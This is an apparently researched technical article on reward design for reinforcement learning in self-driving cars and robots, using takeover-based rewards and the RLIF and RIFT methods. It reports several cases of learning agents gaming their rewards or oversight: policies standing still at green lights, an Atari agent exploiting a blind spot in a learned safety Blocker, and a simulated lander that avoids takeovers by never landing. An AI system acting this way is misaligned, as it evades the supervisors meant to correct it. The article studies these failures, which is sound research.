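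| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and traffic rules | 34.2% / 21.2% | 42.5% / 61.9% | 23.2% / 16.7% |
| With style and comfort | 64.0% / 36.3% | 35.5% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| With risk penalty | 73.1% / 48.4% | 19.6% / 38.8% | 7.3% / 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that their reward cut collisions by 21% on average. That figure matches the percentage-point difference from the second reward, and the relative reduction was about 40%. But the car left the road more often, which cancelled out roughly half of the gain. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. Even the best policy collided in a fifth of its trips in light traffic.

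The rise in trips that left the road also illustrates a danger of reward shaping. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, because distance from other cars is usually a sign of safe driving but isn't the goal. A policy rewarded for keeping clear of cars may do so by driving onto the verge. Computing the penalty also requires the position, size and speed of nearby vehicles. A simulator provides these exactly, but a real car has to estimate them. A reward based on takeovers doesn't need these estimates.

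Other researchers have used the same basic idea. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists simpler versions, such as penalties when a collision is moments away and rewards for keeping a safe time gap behind the vehicle in front. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) samples the risk around the car or along its planned path, and argues that this guides learning better than a penalty given only at the crash. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a model that interprets images and language judges the danger from several consecutive camera frames. Methods that compared single images with a fixed goal did badly in the same tests. The paper's explanation is that one image cannot show how a situation is developing, for example when a pedestrian is near a crossing.

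A designer can also vary the collision penalty by who gets hurt. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road. On these figures alone, a car that had to either leave the road or hit another vehicle would lose fewer points by hitting the vehicle. A designer who adds severity to a reward therefore still has to check how it ranks outcomes.

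All but one of these methods still add risk and progress together, so enough progress can outweigh some risk. The exception may be *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains separate critics to estimate danger alongside the usual critic that estimates reward. It then uses a Lagrangian method, a standard way of optimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit, to steer the policy toward actions that count as safe. In principle, this rules out the trade in the first example because extra speed cannot offset risk beyond the limit, though someone still has to choose the limit and define danger. At junctions, the method led to fewer collisions and more efficient crossings than the comparison algorithms.

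### Back to a simple reward

By contrast, *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards with many terms create loopholes, and gives an example from Roach, a widely used system for the CARLA simulator. Roach rewards the car for matching a recommended speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again and they could collect more reward for standing still.

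Their own reward is a descendant of the 2018 one, which they cite as an example of a simple, principled design. At each step the car earns

reward = share of the route completed × soft penalties − T

The share is a percentage, so a whole route is worth 100 points. The soft penalties multiply the reward by factors between 0 and 1 while the car is, for example, speeding. A serious failure such as a collision ends the episode, as a takeover did in 2018. T is an extra 1-point deduction for a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise. Since only progress along the route counts, the car gains nothing by circling the block or choosing easier turns.

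Earlier attempts to use such simple rewards had worked only on roads without other moving traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on batch size, the number of driving steps used for each update. They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which starts from the percentage of the route completed and falls with every infraction. Raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 steps increased the score from 21 to 38 with the simple reward but reduced it from 34 to 2 with Roach's reward, because the policy trained with Roach's reward settled into not driving on many routes.

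A policy trained with the simple reward for 300 million steps scored 64, compared with 22 for the original version of Roach. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. A hand-programmed planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the hazards on each route.

This is good evidence that a reward based on progress and episode endings can work in traffic, which the 2018 experiment could not show. But the new reward also fails the check on preference orderings. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the deduction small on purpose, so that the car would not lose points for starting to drive. They rely on the highest possible score going to a car that completes the route without an infraction.

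That guarantee covers only perfect driving. Without discounting, a car that always stops safely halfway earns 50 points per trip, while one that crashes immediately on four trips in ten and completes the rest averages 59.6. Until a policy is close to perfect, how the reward ranks imperfect drivers matters more than its score for a perfect one.

The trade-off between speed and risk also remains. The reward has no term for arriving sooner. Jaeger and colleagues rely on a discount factor of 0.99 instead, and as the earlier table shows, waiting still lowers the return considerably. Their car averaged 16.4 km/h against the hand-programmed planner's 12.5 and hit other vehicles twice as often. The planner's advance information may explain much of that difference, so the comparison doesn't show that discounting was the cause.

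Rewarding progress along the route also did not ensure that the car followed it. One of its two most common failures was taking a wrong turn, usually by missing a motorway exit. This probably had more to do with the policy's input than with the reward. The researchers had given the policy the planned route only inside junctions, so that the car could choose its own lane, and they noticed that the car then sometimes turned the wrong way.

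This training would be hard to repeat with takeovers. At ten steps per second, 300 million steps would take more than 8,000 hours of driving, and a safety driver would have to end each failed episode and put the car back on the road.

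## Rewards that penalise takeovers

A reward can depend only on takeovers and not on distance. A penalty reward gives −1 at a takeover and 0 at every other step. A survival reward gives +1 for every step without a takeover and 0 at a takeover.

Neither reward includes a bonus for speed, so a car can't make up for extra takeovers by driving faster, as it could under the distance reward. A careful policy with one takeover per 1,000 steps scores higher than a hasty one with one per 100, for any discount factor below 1. But both rewards depend on takeovers per step, and steps measure time. If two cars each need one takeover per kilometre and one drives half as fast, the slower car has half as many takeovers per step and scores higher. The rewards therefore favour driving slowly or, at the extreme, not moving at all.

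### When the two rewards agree

Suppose that only takeovers end an episode, and that the driver takes over after T steps. The penalty reward then totals −γᵀ, a single −1 discounted T times. The survival reward totals 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹, which equals (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Therefore

survival total = (1 + penalty total) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a takeover after 50 steps gives a return of −0.61 under the penalty reward and 39.5 under the survival reward. A takeover after 100 steps gives −0.37 and 63.4. In both cases, the survival return is 100 × (1 + penalty return), before rounding. This conversion applies to every drive and therefore to averages over many drives, so a policy that scores higher under one reward also scores higher under the other.

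The penalty reward must be discounted for a drive's total reward to depend on when the takeover happens. Without discounting, every drive that ends in a takeover totals −1, whether the takeover comes after ten metres or ten kilometres.

The two rewards also rank policies the same way if the driver hands control back after each takeover and the drive goes on indefinitely, because they then differ by exactly 1 at every step, which shifts every policy's total by the same amount. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a method for training robots from takeovers, relies on this equivalence to use the penalty reward in its algorithm and the survival reward in its proofs.

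### Arriving and standing still

The two rewards no longer agree when reaching the destination also ends an episode, because the car earns nothing after it arrives. Arriving loses the car nothing under the penalty reward, where the most it can earn is zero, but under the survival reward it loses every point it could have earned by driving on.

With γ = 0.99, a car that arrives after 100 steps has a return of 0 under the penalty reward and 63.4 under the survival reward. A car that circles the block until the driver takes over after 300 steps has returns of −0.05 and 95.1, respectively. The circling car therefore scores lower than the arriving car under the penalty reward but higher under the survival reward.

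Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe the same effect in imitation methods that score each step by how closely it resembles an expert's behaviour. Some of these methods can only give positive scores. In the paper's example, the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal, but a learner can also go back from the second state to the first and repeat the move. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal scores higher than looping only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move.

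Their remedy is to learn a separate reward for the time after an episode ends. A designer who uses the survival reward for driving could do something similar by adding a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) on arrival, which is 100 points when γ = 0.99. The car would have received the same amount by driving forever, so every trip without a takeover would score 100 points, and the two rewards would again rank policies the same way.

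Deducting points at each step to encourage faster progress creates the opposite problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes one that deducts a point at every step, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. A driving policy could do this by provoking a takeover. If a takeover deducts 1 point and γ = 0.99, then with any deduction above 0.01 per step, the policy loses fewer points by provoking a takeover immediately than by driving forever.

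The table applies the distance, penalty and survival rewards to a 100-metre trip, with a full speed of 1 metre per step and γ = 0.99.

| What the car does | Distance reward | Penalty reward | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked and the driver lets it | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Drives halfway before a takeover | 39.5 | −0.61 | 39.5 |
| Arrives at half speed | 43.3 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Arrives at full speed | 63.4 | 0 | 63.4 |

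If the driver tolerates the car standing still, doing so is optimal under both the penalty reward and the survival reward, though under the penalty reward arriving is equally good. Standing still earns nothing under the distance reward.

Like the distance reward, the penalty and survival rewards fail the preference check that Knox and colleagues proposed. People would rank a parked car below a successful trip, but the penalty reward scores the two equally and the survival reward scores the parked car higher. Under the penalty reward, driving off is as good as staying parked only if success is certain, so any risk of failure favours staying parked. The distance reward, by contrast, favours driving off however high the risk.

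Whether a car learns to stand still depends on the driver's takeover strategy. A driver with traffic queuing behind will take over if the car stays stopped at a green light, so standing still is penalised too. On an empty test track, the driver may wait instead, so the car isn't penalised. At least one driving agent has learned to stay parked.

Designers can also penalise standing still directly. The reward in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) deducts 1 point when the car's speed falls below 0.2 metres per second and 100 points for a collision. Without discounting, waiting for 100 steps therefore incurs the same total penalty as a collision, which brings back the incentive to take risks instead of waiting.

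### Blocking dangerous actions

An early form of the penalty kept a separate reward for the task. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games while a person watched every frame. When an agent chose an action that the person considered catastrophic, the person blocked it and sent a safe action to the game instead. The agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward for that step, and the ordinary game score at all other steps.

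The researchers slowed the games down so that a person could react in time. After about four and a half hours, they trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the games ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where Saunders and colleagues had chosen simple catastrophes, the agents caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, blocking reduced the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. Dying at the right moment in this game lets the player repeat the easy first level and earn more points, and after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where an earlier version of the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. Reinforcement learning might exploit a safety driver's misjudgements in the same way.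 The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them. The agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn by playing. The Pong agent kept causing them because it forgot what it had learned. As it continued learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. It stopped attempting such actions completely only when the researchers froze its network and made it always take its top choice. This is a reason to keep a safety driver in the car while the policy is still learning, even after a long run without takeovers.

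The human time came to about four hours for Pong, which Saunders and colleagues break down as

time = seconds per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The person took 0.8 seconds per decision, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The agent at first attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 decisions, but after it learned to avoid them, it attempted one about once in 100,000. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

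Takeovers also become rarer as a car improves, so each hour of a safety driver's time yields fewer examples. *UniIntervene++* (2026) returns to automating the supervisor, this time for real-world robots. A learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, and a human remains as a backup.

### LaND: predicting takeovers and planning around them

Takeovers can also guide a vehicle without training a policy on a reward. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. A person followed with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then returned it to the sidewalk and handed back control.

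Every half metre, the robot stored its camera image, its steering command and whether the person had taken over. In six hours it covered 17.4 km and collected 34,800 records with 1,926 takeovers, or about one every 9 metres.

Kahn and colleagues used these records to train a network that takes the current image and a sequence of possible steering commands. For each command in the sequence, the network estimates the probability that the person will have taken over by then. Since few records showed a takeover, the researchers made sure that half the sequences in each training batch ended in one. If a takeover came before the end of a sequence, they filled the rest with random commands and labelled all of those as takeovers too, which taught the network that no later command can undo a takeover.

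While driving, a planner searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest sum of predicted takeover probabilities. The robot carries out only the first command, takes a new image and plans again. The planner can also add a penalty for departing from a desired heading, such as a left turn at a junction, but the test routes had no junctions and the researchers set its weight to zero.

The labels after a takeover make this sum closely related to the survival reward. If the network predicts a takeover halfway through a sequence, every command from that point on adds about 1 to the sum. The sequence with the latest predicted takeover has the lowest sum, so the planner in effect maximises an undiscounted survival reward over a short horizon. The experiment didn't reward progress, but the planner chose only the robot's heading, so it couldn't avoid takeovers by stopping.

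On 2.3 km of sidewalk outside the training data, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres per takeover, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning and 2.0 metres for a reimplementation of the 2018 method from Kendall and colleagues. A third of LaND's drives went further than 50 metres, and one went more than 400 metres. Neither of the other methods reached 50 metres.

The comparison with the 2018 method is weak. Kendall and colleagues let their car collect its own data during training, so if the critic overrated a command, the car would try it and the critic's estimate would come down. Kahn and colleagues trained the 2018 method on a fixed dataset, where this correction can't happen. They also had to assemble the method from other people's code because the original code was unavailable, and they changed the reward from speed to −1 at a takeover and 0 otherwise.

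The changed reward may matter least. If the robot drives at a steady speed, distance is proportional to the number of steps, so the distance, survival and penalty rewards in principle all rank policies in the same order, as long as only takeovers end an episode. The fixed data more likely explain the result of 2 metres, which is much worse than the average of 9 metres in the data.

Behavioural cloning was also at a disadvantage because it copied the steering of learned policies that often needed a human to take over. It used the same dataset, leaving out everything within 2 metres of a takeover. A policy cloned from a skilled human driver might have done better than 13.4 metres. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate the rival methods perfectly, partly because many of them add noise to the driving while collecting data.

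In another test, LaND drove 101.2 metres per takeover on 1.3 km of new sidewalk. After further training on data from that drive, it drove 218.3 metres per takeover on the same stretch. Takeovers fell from about 13 to 6, though part of the drop may come from familiarity with the route.

### RLIF: learning from the decision to take over

The main argument for using takeovers as a reward is that noticing an error is easier than correcting it well. A passenger who can't drive can still tell that a car is too close to a cyclist. A learner that learns to avoid whatever made its supervisor step in may therefore end up better than the supervisor, whereas one that only copies the supervisor's corrections is limited by their quality.

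Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it should have learned to avoid the situation.

Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (RLIF) works in rounds. The policy controls the robot while a supervisor watches. When the supervisor takes over, the algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the policy's last action before the takeover. Every other step gets 0. The supervisor can control the robot for a few steps and then hand it back, so one episode may contain several takeovers. All the steps, including those under the supervisor's control, go into one dataset, and an off-policy algorithm trains the policy on it before the next round. The policy can learn to use the supervisor's actions if they lead to fewer takeovers, but it isn't required to copy them.

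This only works if takeovers reveal something about the quality of the policy's actions. Luo and colleagues assume that the supervisor compares the policy's action with the one the supervisor would have taken. The probability of a takeover is

β, if Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(s, policy's action) + δ

1 − β, otherwise

Q_ref is the supervisor's judgement of how well things will go after an action in situation s, and δ is how much worse the policy's action can be before the supervisor objects. The supervisor follows this rule with probability β, typically 0.95, and otherwise does the opposite. A supervisor can be much better at judging actions than at controlling the robot, as with the passenger who can't drive.

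### What the theorem guarantees

Under this assumption, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy that maximises the takeover reward can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_sup) + δε / (1 − γ)

Each V is a value measured by the true goal of the task, which the learner never observes. V* is the value of the best policy, V_sup is that of the supervisor's own behaviour, and V_ref is that of a policy as good as the supervisor's judgement. The minimum selects the better of the supervisor's behaviour and judgement. In the last term, ε is the share of situations in which the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor or from the V_ref policy, whichever share is larger. The learned policy can lose up to δ each time it does so without causing a takeover, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up these losses over time, with later losses discounted.

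Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the supervisor's judgement corresponds to 95 and the supervisor's own behaviour to 60. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5, so the learned policy is at most 10 points worse than the best. The researchers derive a similar limit for DAgger, a standard form of interactive imitation learning, but that limit uses the supervisor's behaviour and not their judgement, so here it is 45 points. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem compares worst-case guarantees, so DAgger could still do better on a particular task.

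The guarantee also depends heavily on δ. Suppose a good driver earns 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 100 with γ = 0.99. A car that stands still for one step and then drives equally well earns 99. If δ is 1, the supervisor has no reason to take over at this step or any later one, so the car can stand still forever and lose all 100 points. This is exactly the loss that the last term allows when δ and ε are both 1. A real driver would notice the growing delay, but the modelled supervisor judges each action separately.

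In their simulations, Luo and colleagues used a relative threshold: a takeover was likely when the policy's action was worth less than 97% of the supervisor's. The one-step pause in this example is worth 99%, which is above the threshold. The assumption can also fail outright. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found that a simulated lunar lander trained with RLIF avoided takeovers by never landing.

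### Results with good and bad supervisors

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks. A robotic hand had to turn a pen to a target position, and a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move forward. The supervisors were computer programs that the researchers had trained to different levels of skill. In the table, the pen scores are success rates in per cent, and on the other two tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the supervisor takes over and the policy learns to copy the corrections.

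| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker | about 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
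| Hopper | about 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Policies trained with RLIF outperformed their weaker supervisors. When the supervisor could turn the pen only 10% of the time, the learned policy succeeded 64% of the time. HG-DAgger did much worse with poor supervisors, as expected of a method that copies them.

But these supervisors were unusual because their judgement could be much better than their control. On the walker task, even the supervisor that scored 20 judged the policy's actions with a value function from a program that scored about 110. When the researchers replaced this value function with one at level 60, RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8, and at level 10 it fell to 33.6. The results therefore show that good judgement can make up for poor control, but not that a supervisor who controls a robot badly will judge it well.

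Luo and colleagues also gave the policies 10 to 50 expert demonstrations before training began on the simulated tasks. Cloning these alone gave a success rate of 54.1% on the pen task, only about 10 points below RLIF's 64% with the weakest supervisor. RLIF improved on cloning by much more on the walker and hopper tasks, where cloning scored 44.5 and 64.8.

The researchers report that RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant, but the averages in their results come to about 1.4 times on the pen, 1.5 on the walker and 2.1 on the hopper. With the best walker supervisor, RLIF scored 109.0, lower than the 112.7 scored by a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers.

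Making the takeovers random tests whether their timing matters. On the pen task, random takeovers cut RLIF's average success rate from 77.8% to 35.1%, well below the rate from cloning the demonstrations. A penalty that falls on good and bad actions alike can therefore be worse than no penalty. On the hopper task, the average fell only from 108.5 to 90.9, so the policy must have learned much of the task from something other than the timing, probably the demonstrations or the stretches under the supervisor's control.

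### From robot arms to cars

Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with a human supervisor, who took over by touching a 3D mouse. Training for each task started with five imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds. Takeovers by a person were informative enough to train the arm without a programmed reward for either task.

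Later work on robots has often added a reward for the task. *GAINS* (2026) compared RLIF's original reward with a version that also rewarded success and penalised unsafe behaviour. On a cabinet-opening task, the two did about equally well for the first 3,000 steps. Performance with the original reward then fell rapidly because the robot was mainly learning to avoid takeovers. HIL-SERL, which also learns from human takeovers, combines sparse rewards with demonstrations and the robot's own experience, according to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025).

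None of these experiments used a car. The closest was LaND's sidewalk robot, which averaged about 3 km/h while collecting data and could hit an obstacle without much harm. The robot arm's episodes lasted at most five seconds, so an operator could easily notice that it was making no progress.

Delay would also matter more in a car. RLIF puts the −1 on the action just before the takeover, a tenth of a second earlier at ten steps per second. If the driver reacts two seconds after a mistake, the mistake is 20 steps back. With RLIF's discount factor of 0.99, about 82% of the penalty still reaches that action, compared with 12% at the 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used. But the actions in between receive more of the penalty, including any sensible attempt by the car to recover, and the algorithm needs many similar drives to identify the action at fault.

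## Why avoiding takeovers does not determine good driving

Under the penalty reward, a parked car and a car that completes its trip can both score zero. Pronovost and colleagues argue that such ties are normal. For most takeover strategies, many different policies avoid takeovers equally well, and some never do what the passenger wanted.

Suppose a car at a junction can wait, turn safely or turn unsafely. The driver takes over only if the car begins the unsafe turn, so that turn scores −1 and the other two options score 0. More data can't distinguish waiting from turning safely, because every takeover at this junction would still be for an unsafe turn. A more attentive driver wouldn't help either, unless that driver also took over when the car waited too long.

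Takeovers don't distinguish waiting from turning safely, so something else determines which the car does. In RLIF, it is a bonus for randomness, which the underlying algorithm adds so that the policy keeps trying different actions. Since only this bonus affects the choice, the policy waits half the time and turns safely the other half.

Now suppose the car starts takeover training with a prior policy, perhaps cloned from human driving. At this junction, the prior policy waits with probability 0.1, turns safely with probability 0.6 and turns unsafely with probability 0.3. A method that drops the unsafe turn but otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior keeps the ratio between the other two probabilities the same. Dividing each by their sum, 0.7, gives about 0.14 for waiting and 0.86 for the safe turn.

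### Takeovers as a constraint on policies

The general argument starts from how often a policy does each thing. Let d(s, a) be the share of its driving that a policy spends giving command a in situation s, with later steps discounted:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(situation s and command a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the driver takes over when the car gives command a in situation s, then

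takeover rate = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The takeover rate is this weighted sum over all situations and commands, so it is linear in the shares. If one policy has a rate of 2% and another 4%, a policy whose shares lie halfway between theirs has a rate of 3%.

In the junction example, a policy has three shares, one for each option, which add up to 1. Every policy is therefore a point in a triangle whose corners stand for always waiting, always turning safely and always turning unsafely. The takeover rate is 1 at the unsafe corner and falls linearly to 0 at the opposite edge. Every mixture of waiting and turning safely lies on that edge, so they all avoid takeovers equally well.

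With more situations and commands, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same shape and notes that its corners come from policies that never act at random. A linear quantity such as the takeover rate reaches its minimum on a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. The argument assumes that the car could follow any policy, including random ones. A neural network can represent only some policies, so Pronovost and colleagues treat the geometry as an idealisation.

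Avoiding takeovers can rule out a command that the driver would let pass. If entering a junction at a certain speed means that every later command leads to a takeover, the policy must avoid entering at that speed, even though the driver wouldn't have reacted yet. A policy trained to avoid takeovers therefore accounts for the later effects of its commands, but only up to the next takeover.

### How informative a takeover strategy is

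The size of the face depends on when the driver takes over. If the driver took over whenever the car departed from ideal driving, the face would be a single point, the ideal policy, but it would be very large if the driver took over only in response to one dangerous command in one situation.

Size alone isn't what matters, though. A large face is harmless if all the policies on it drive about equally well. Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure informativeness by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face:

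gap = max Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r*(s, a)

Here d and d′ are the shares of two policies with the fewest possible takeovers, and r* is the true reward, which the learner never observes. A small gap means that the strategy is informative.

Suppose the safe turn is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. If the driver takes over only to stop the unsafe turn, both turning safely and waiting avoid takeovers, so the gap between the best and worst policies with no takeovers is 1. If the driver also takes over when the car waits for no reason, only the safe turn avoids a takeover and the gap is 0. If the safe turn can be smooth, worth 1, or jerky, worth 0.9, and the driver tolerates both, the gap is 0.1. Any method that finds a policy with no takeovers is then within 0.1 of the best such policy, regardless of how it chooses among them.

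These are averages per step. Dividing them by 1 − γ gives the differences in total discounted reward, so with γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 can mean a loss of 10 points over a long drive.

When the gap is large, no tie-breaking rule is always right. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two points, then for any rule that picks one of them, another would be better under some true reward. The prior in the junction example gave a good result because it already favored turning safely over waiting. With the two probabilities swapped, the same method would have waited 86% of the time.

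A company can't calculate the gap for its own safety drivers, because that requires knowing the true reward. It could look for indirect signs of a gap, such as repeated training runs producing policies that all avoid takeovers but drive very differently. Pronovost and colleagues saw this kind of variation between runs of RLIF.

### RIFT: using the prior policy to break ties

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises both takeovers and departures from the prior policy. It maximises the discounted sum of

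−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the prior and ω sets how much the prior counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In each situation it is the average of log π(a) − log π₀(a) over the commands that the new policy gives.

*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits this penalty into two parts. Subtracting the divergence is the same as adding the average of log π₀(a), which rewards commands that are likely under the prior, and the average of −log π(a), the usual bonus for randomness. In the junction example, waiting earns log 0.1 = −2.30 and turning safely earns log 0.6 = −0.51. The prior's log-probabilities therefore reward turning more than waiting, although nobody has written a reward for turning.

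Wang and colleagues also describe when this reward does more than keep the policy near familiar behaviour. If the prior is the best policy for some unknown reward plus a randomness bonus, training with the divergence can amount to maximising that unknown reward and the new one together. A policy cloned from good drivers might therefore carry over some of what those drivers cared about. Wang and colleagues note that, in practice, a prior need not be optimal for any reward.

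Pronovost and colleagues prove a corresponding result for takeovers, assuming that some policy avoids them entirely. As ω shrinks toward zero, RIFT's solution becomes the policy that, among those without takeovers, maximises the sum of the prior's log-probabilities and the randomness bonus. RLIF solves the same problem with a reward of zero in place of the log-probabilities.

If the junction involves a single decision, RIFT chooses each option with probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(−φ(a)/ω). RLIF uses the same rule without the factor π₀. The table shows the result for a large ω and for an ω close to zero.

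| Method | Wait | Turn safely | Turn unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| RLIF, ω = 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| RLIF, ω near 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 12% | 74% | 14% |
| RIFT, ω near 0 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

In theory, RIFT's solution never has a higher takeover rate than the prior, whereas a randomness bonus can increase the rate. For example, if the prior had turned unsafely only 5% of the time, RLIF with ω = 1 would have raised that to 16%.

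The even split between waiting and turning also depends on the car deciding only once. Suppose instead that a car that waits faces the same choice one step later, while a safe turn ends the episode. Each extra step of waiting then brings another chance to earn the randomness bonus. If V is the value of standing at the junction, measured in units of ω, then for RLIF with ω near zero

V = log(1 + e^(γV))

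With γ = 0.99, V is about 3.4. The chance of turning is e^(−V), or about 3% per step, so the car takes 30 steps on average to turn. If a tester made the car always choose its most likely option, the car would wait forever. With the prior's log-probabilities as a reward, the chance of turning is about 90% per step.

### What ending an episode does

In RIFT training, a supervisor watches the policy and presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong. The stop ends the episode and gives the last step a reward of −1, while all other steps get 0. An off-policy algorithm called residual Q-learning then adjusts the prior policy to this reward without needing to know the reward under which the prior already performed well. *MEReQ* (2024) uses the same algorithm but infers the added reward from people's interventions, whereas RIFT fixes it at −1.

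In the 2018 experiment, the critic was trained to expect no further reward after a takeover. Pronovost and colleagues found that this alone can overwhelm the prior. In a test on a simulated lander, they ended episodes the same way but set the takeover reward to zero, which should have left the policy unchanged. The policy still learned to avoid takeovers, and its success rate collapsed.

RIFT therefore treats the drive as continuing after a takeover, even though the recording ends there. If the critic's value estimate for the next situation is 40 and γ = 0.99, the target for a takeover is −1 + 0.99 × 40 = 38.6, which makes a takeover slightly worse than no takeover. Under the 2018 rule, the target would be −1, which leaves out all the reward the car could have received afterwards, including the reward for driving like the prior.

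### The lander that would not land

Pronovost and colleagues tested the argument on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, making a two-legged robot walk and making another robot run. They trained an expert for each task on its true reward, then produced prior policies of varying quality by behavioural cloning of the expert's demonstrations. The supervisor was a program that could stop an episode but not correct the policy. Their version of RLIF was the same method with ω set to zero, so it lacked the supervisor's corrections that Luo and colleagues had used.

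In one lander test, the supervisor stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground. Policies trained with RLIF avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground, while those trained with RIFT landed. On the running task, RLIF produced a robot that bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

The prior didn't make up for everything that the supervisor ignored. When the supervisor watched only the lander's horizontal motion, the RIFT policies that failed crashed into the ground. But RIFT policies could learn behavior that the prior lacked. In another test, the supervisor also stopped descents that the expert would have made. The RIFT policies responded by approaching more slowly, and some circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior had done.

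To vary informativeness more systematically, the supervisor stepped in whenever an action's value fell more than B points below that of the best action. For the lander, where a score of 200 counts as success, B was 1, 3 or 5. RLIF did well under strict supervision and worse as B increased. RIFT improved on the prior across the range, and its advantage over RLIF was greatest with a lenient supervisor and a good prior. This is expected from the geometry, because a lenient supervisor leaves more ties, which a good prior breaks well.

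They also delayed the takeovers by a fixed number of steps, making it harder to tell which action caused each one. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's drop at 32 steps is clear, but its results between 0 and 20 steps are too noisy to show a steady decline, with margins of error of 16 to 27 percentage points. RIFT's 99% doesn't prove that it learns well from late takeovers, because a policy that stays close to a good prior may succeed without learning much from them.

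Random misses by the supervisor did surprisingly little harm to RIFT. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. Random misses reduce the average penalty from 1 to 0.01 but don't change how actions rank against each other. A driver who always overlooks the same fault would change that ranking. Needless stops hurt RIFT more because they also cut episodes short. When they interrupted 99% of otherwise successful episodes, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

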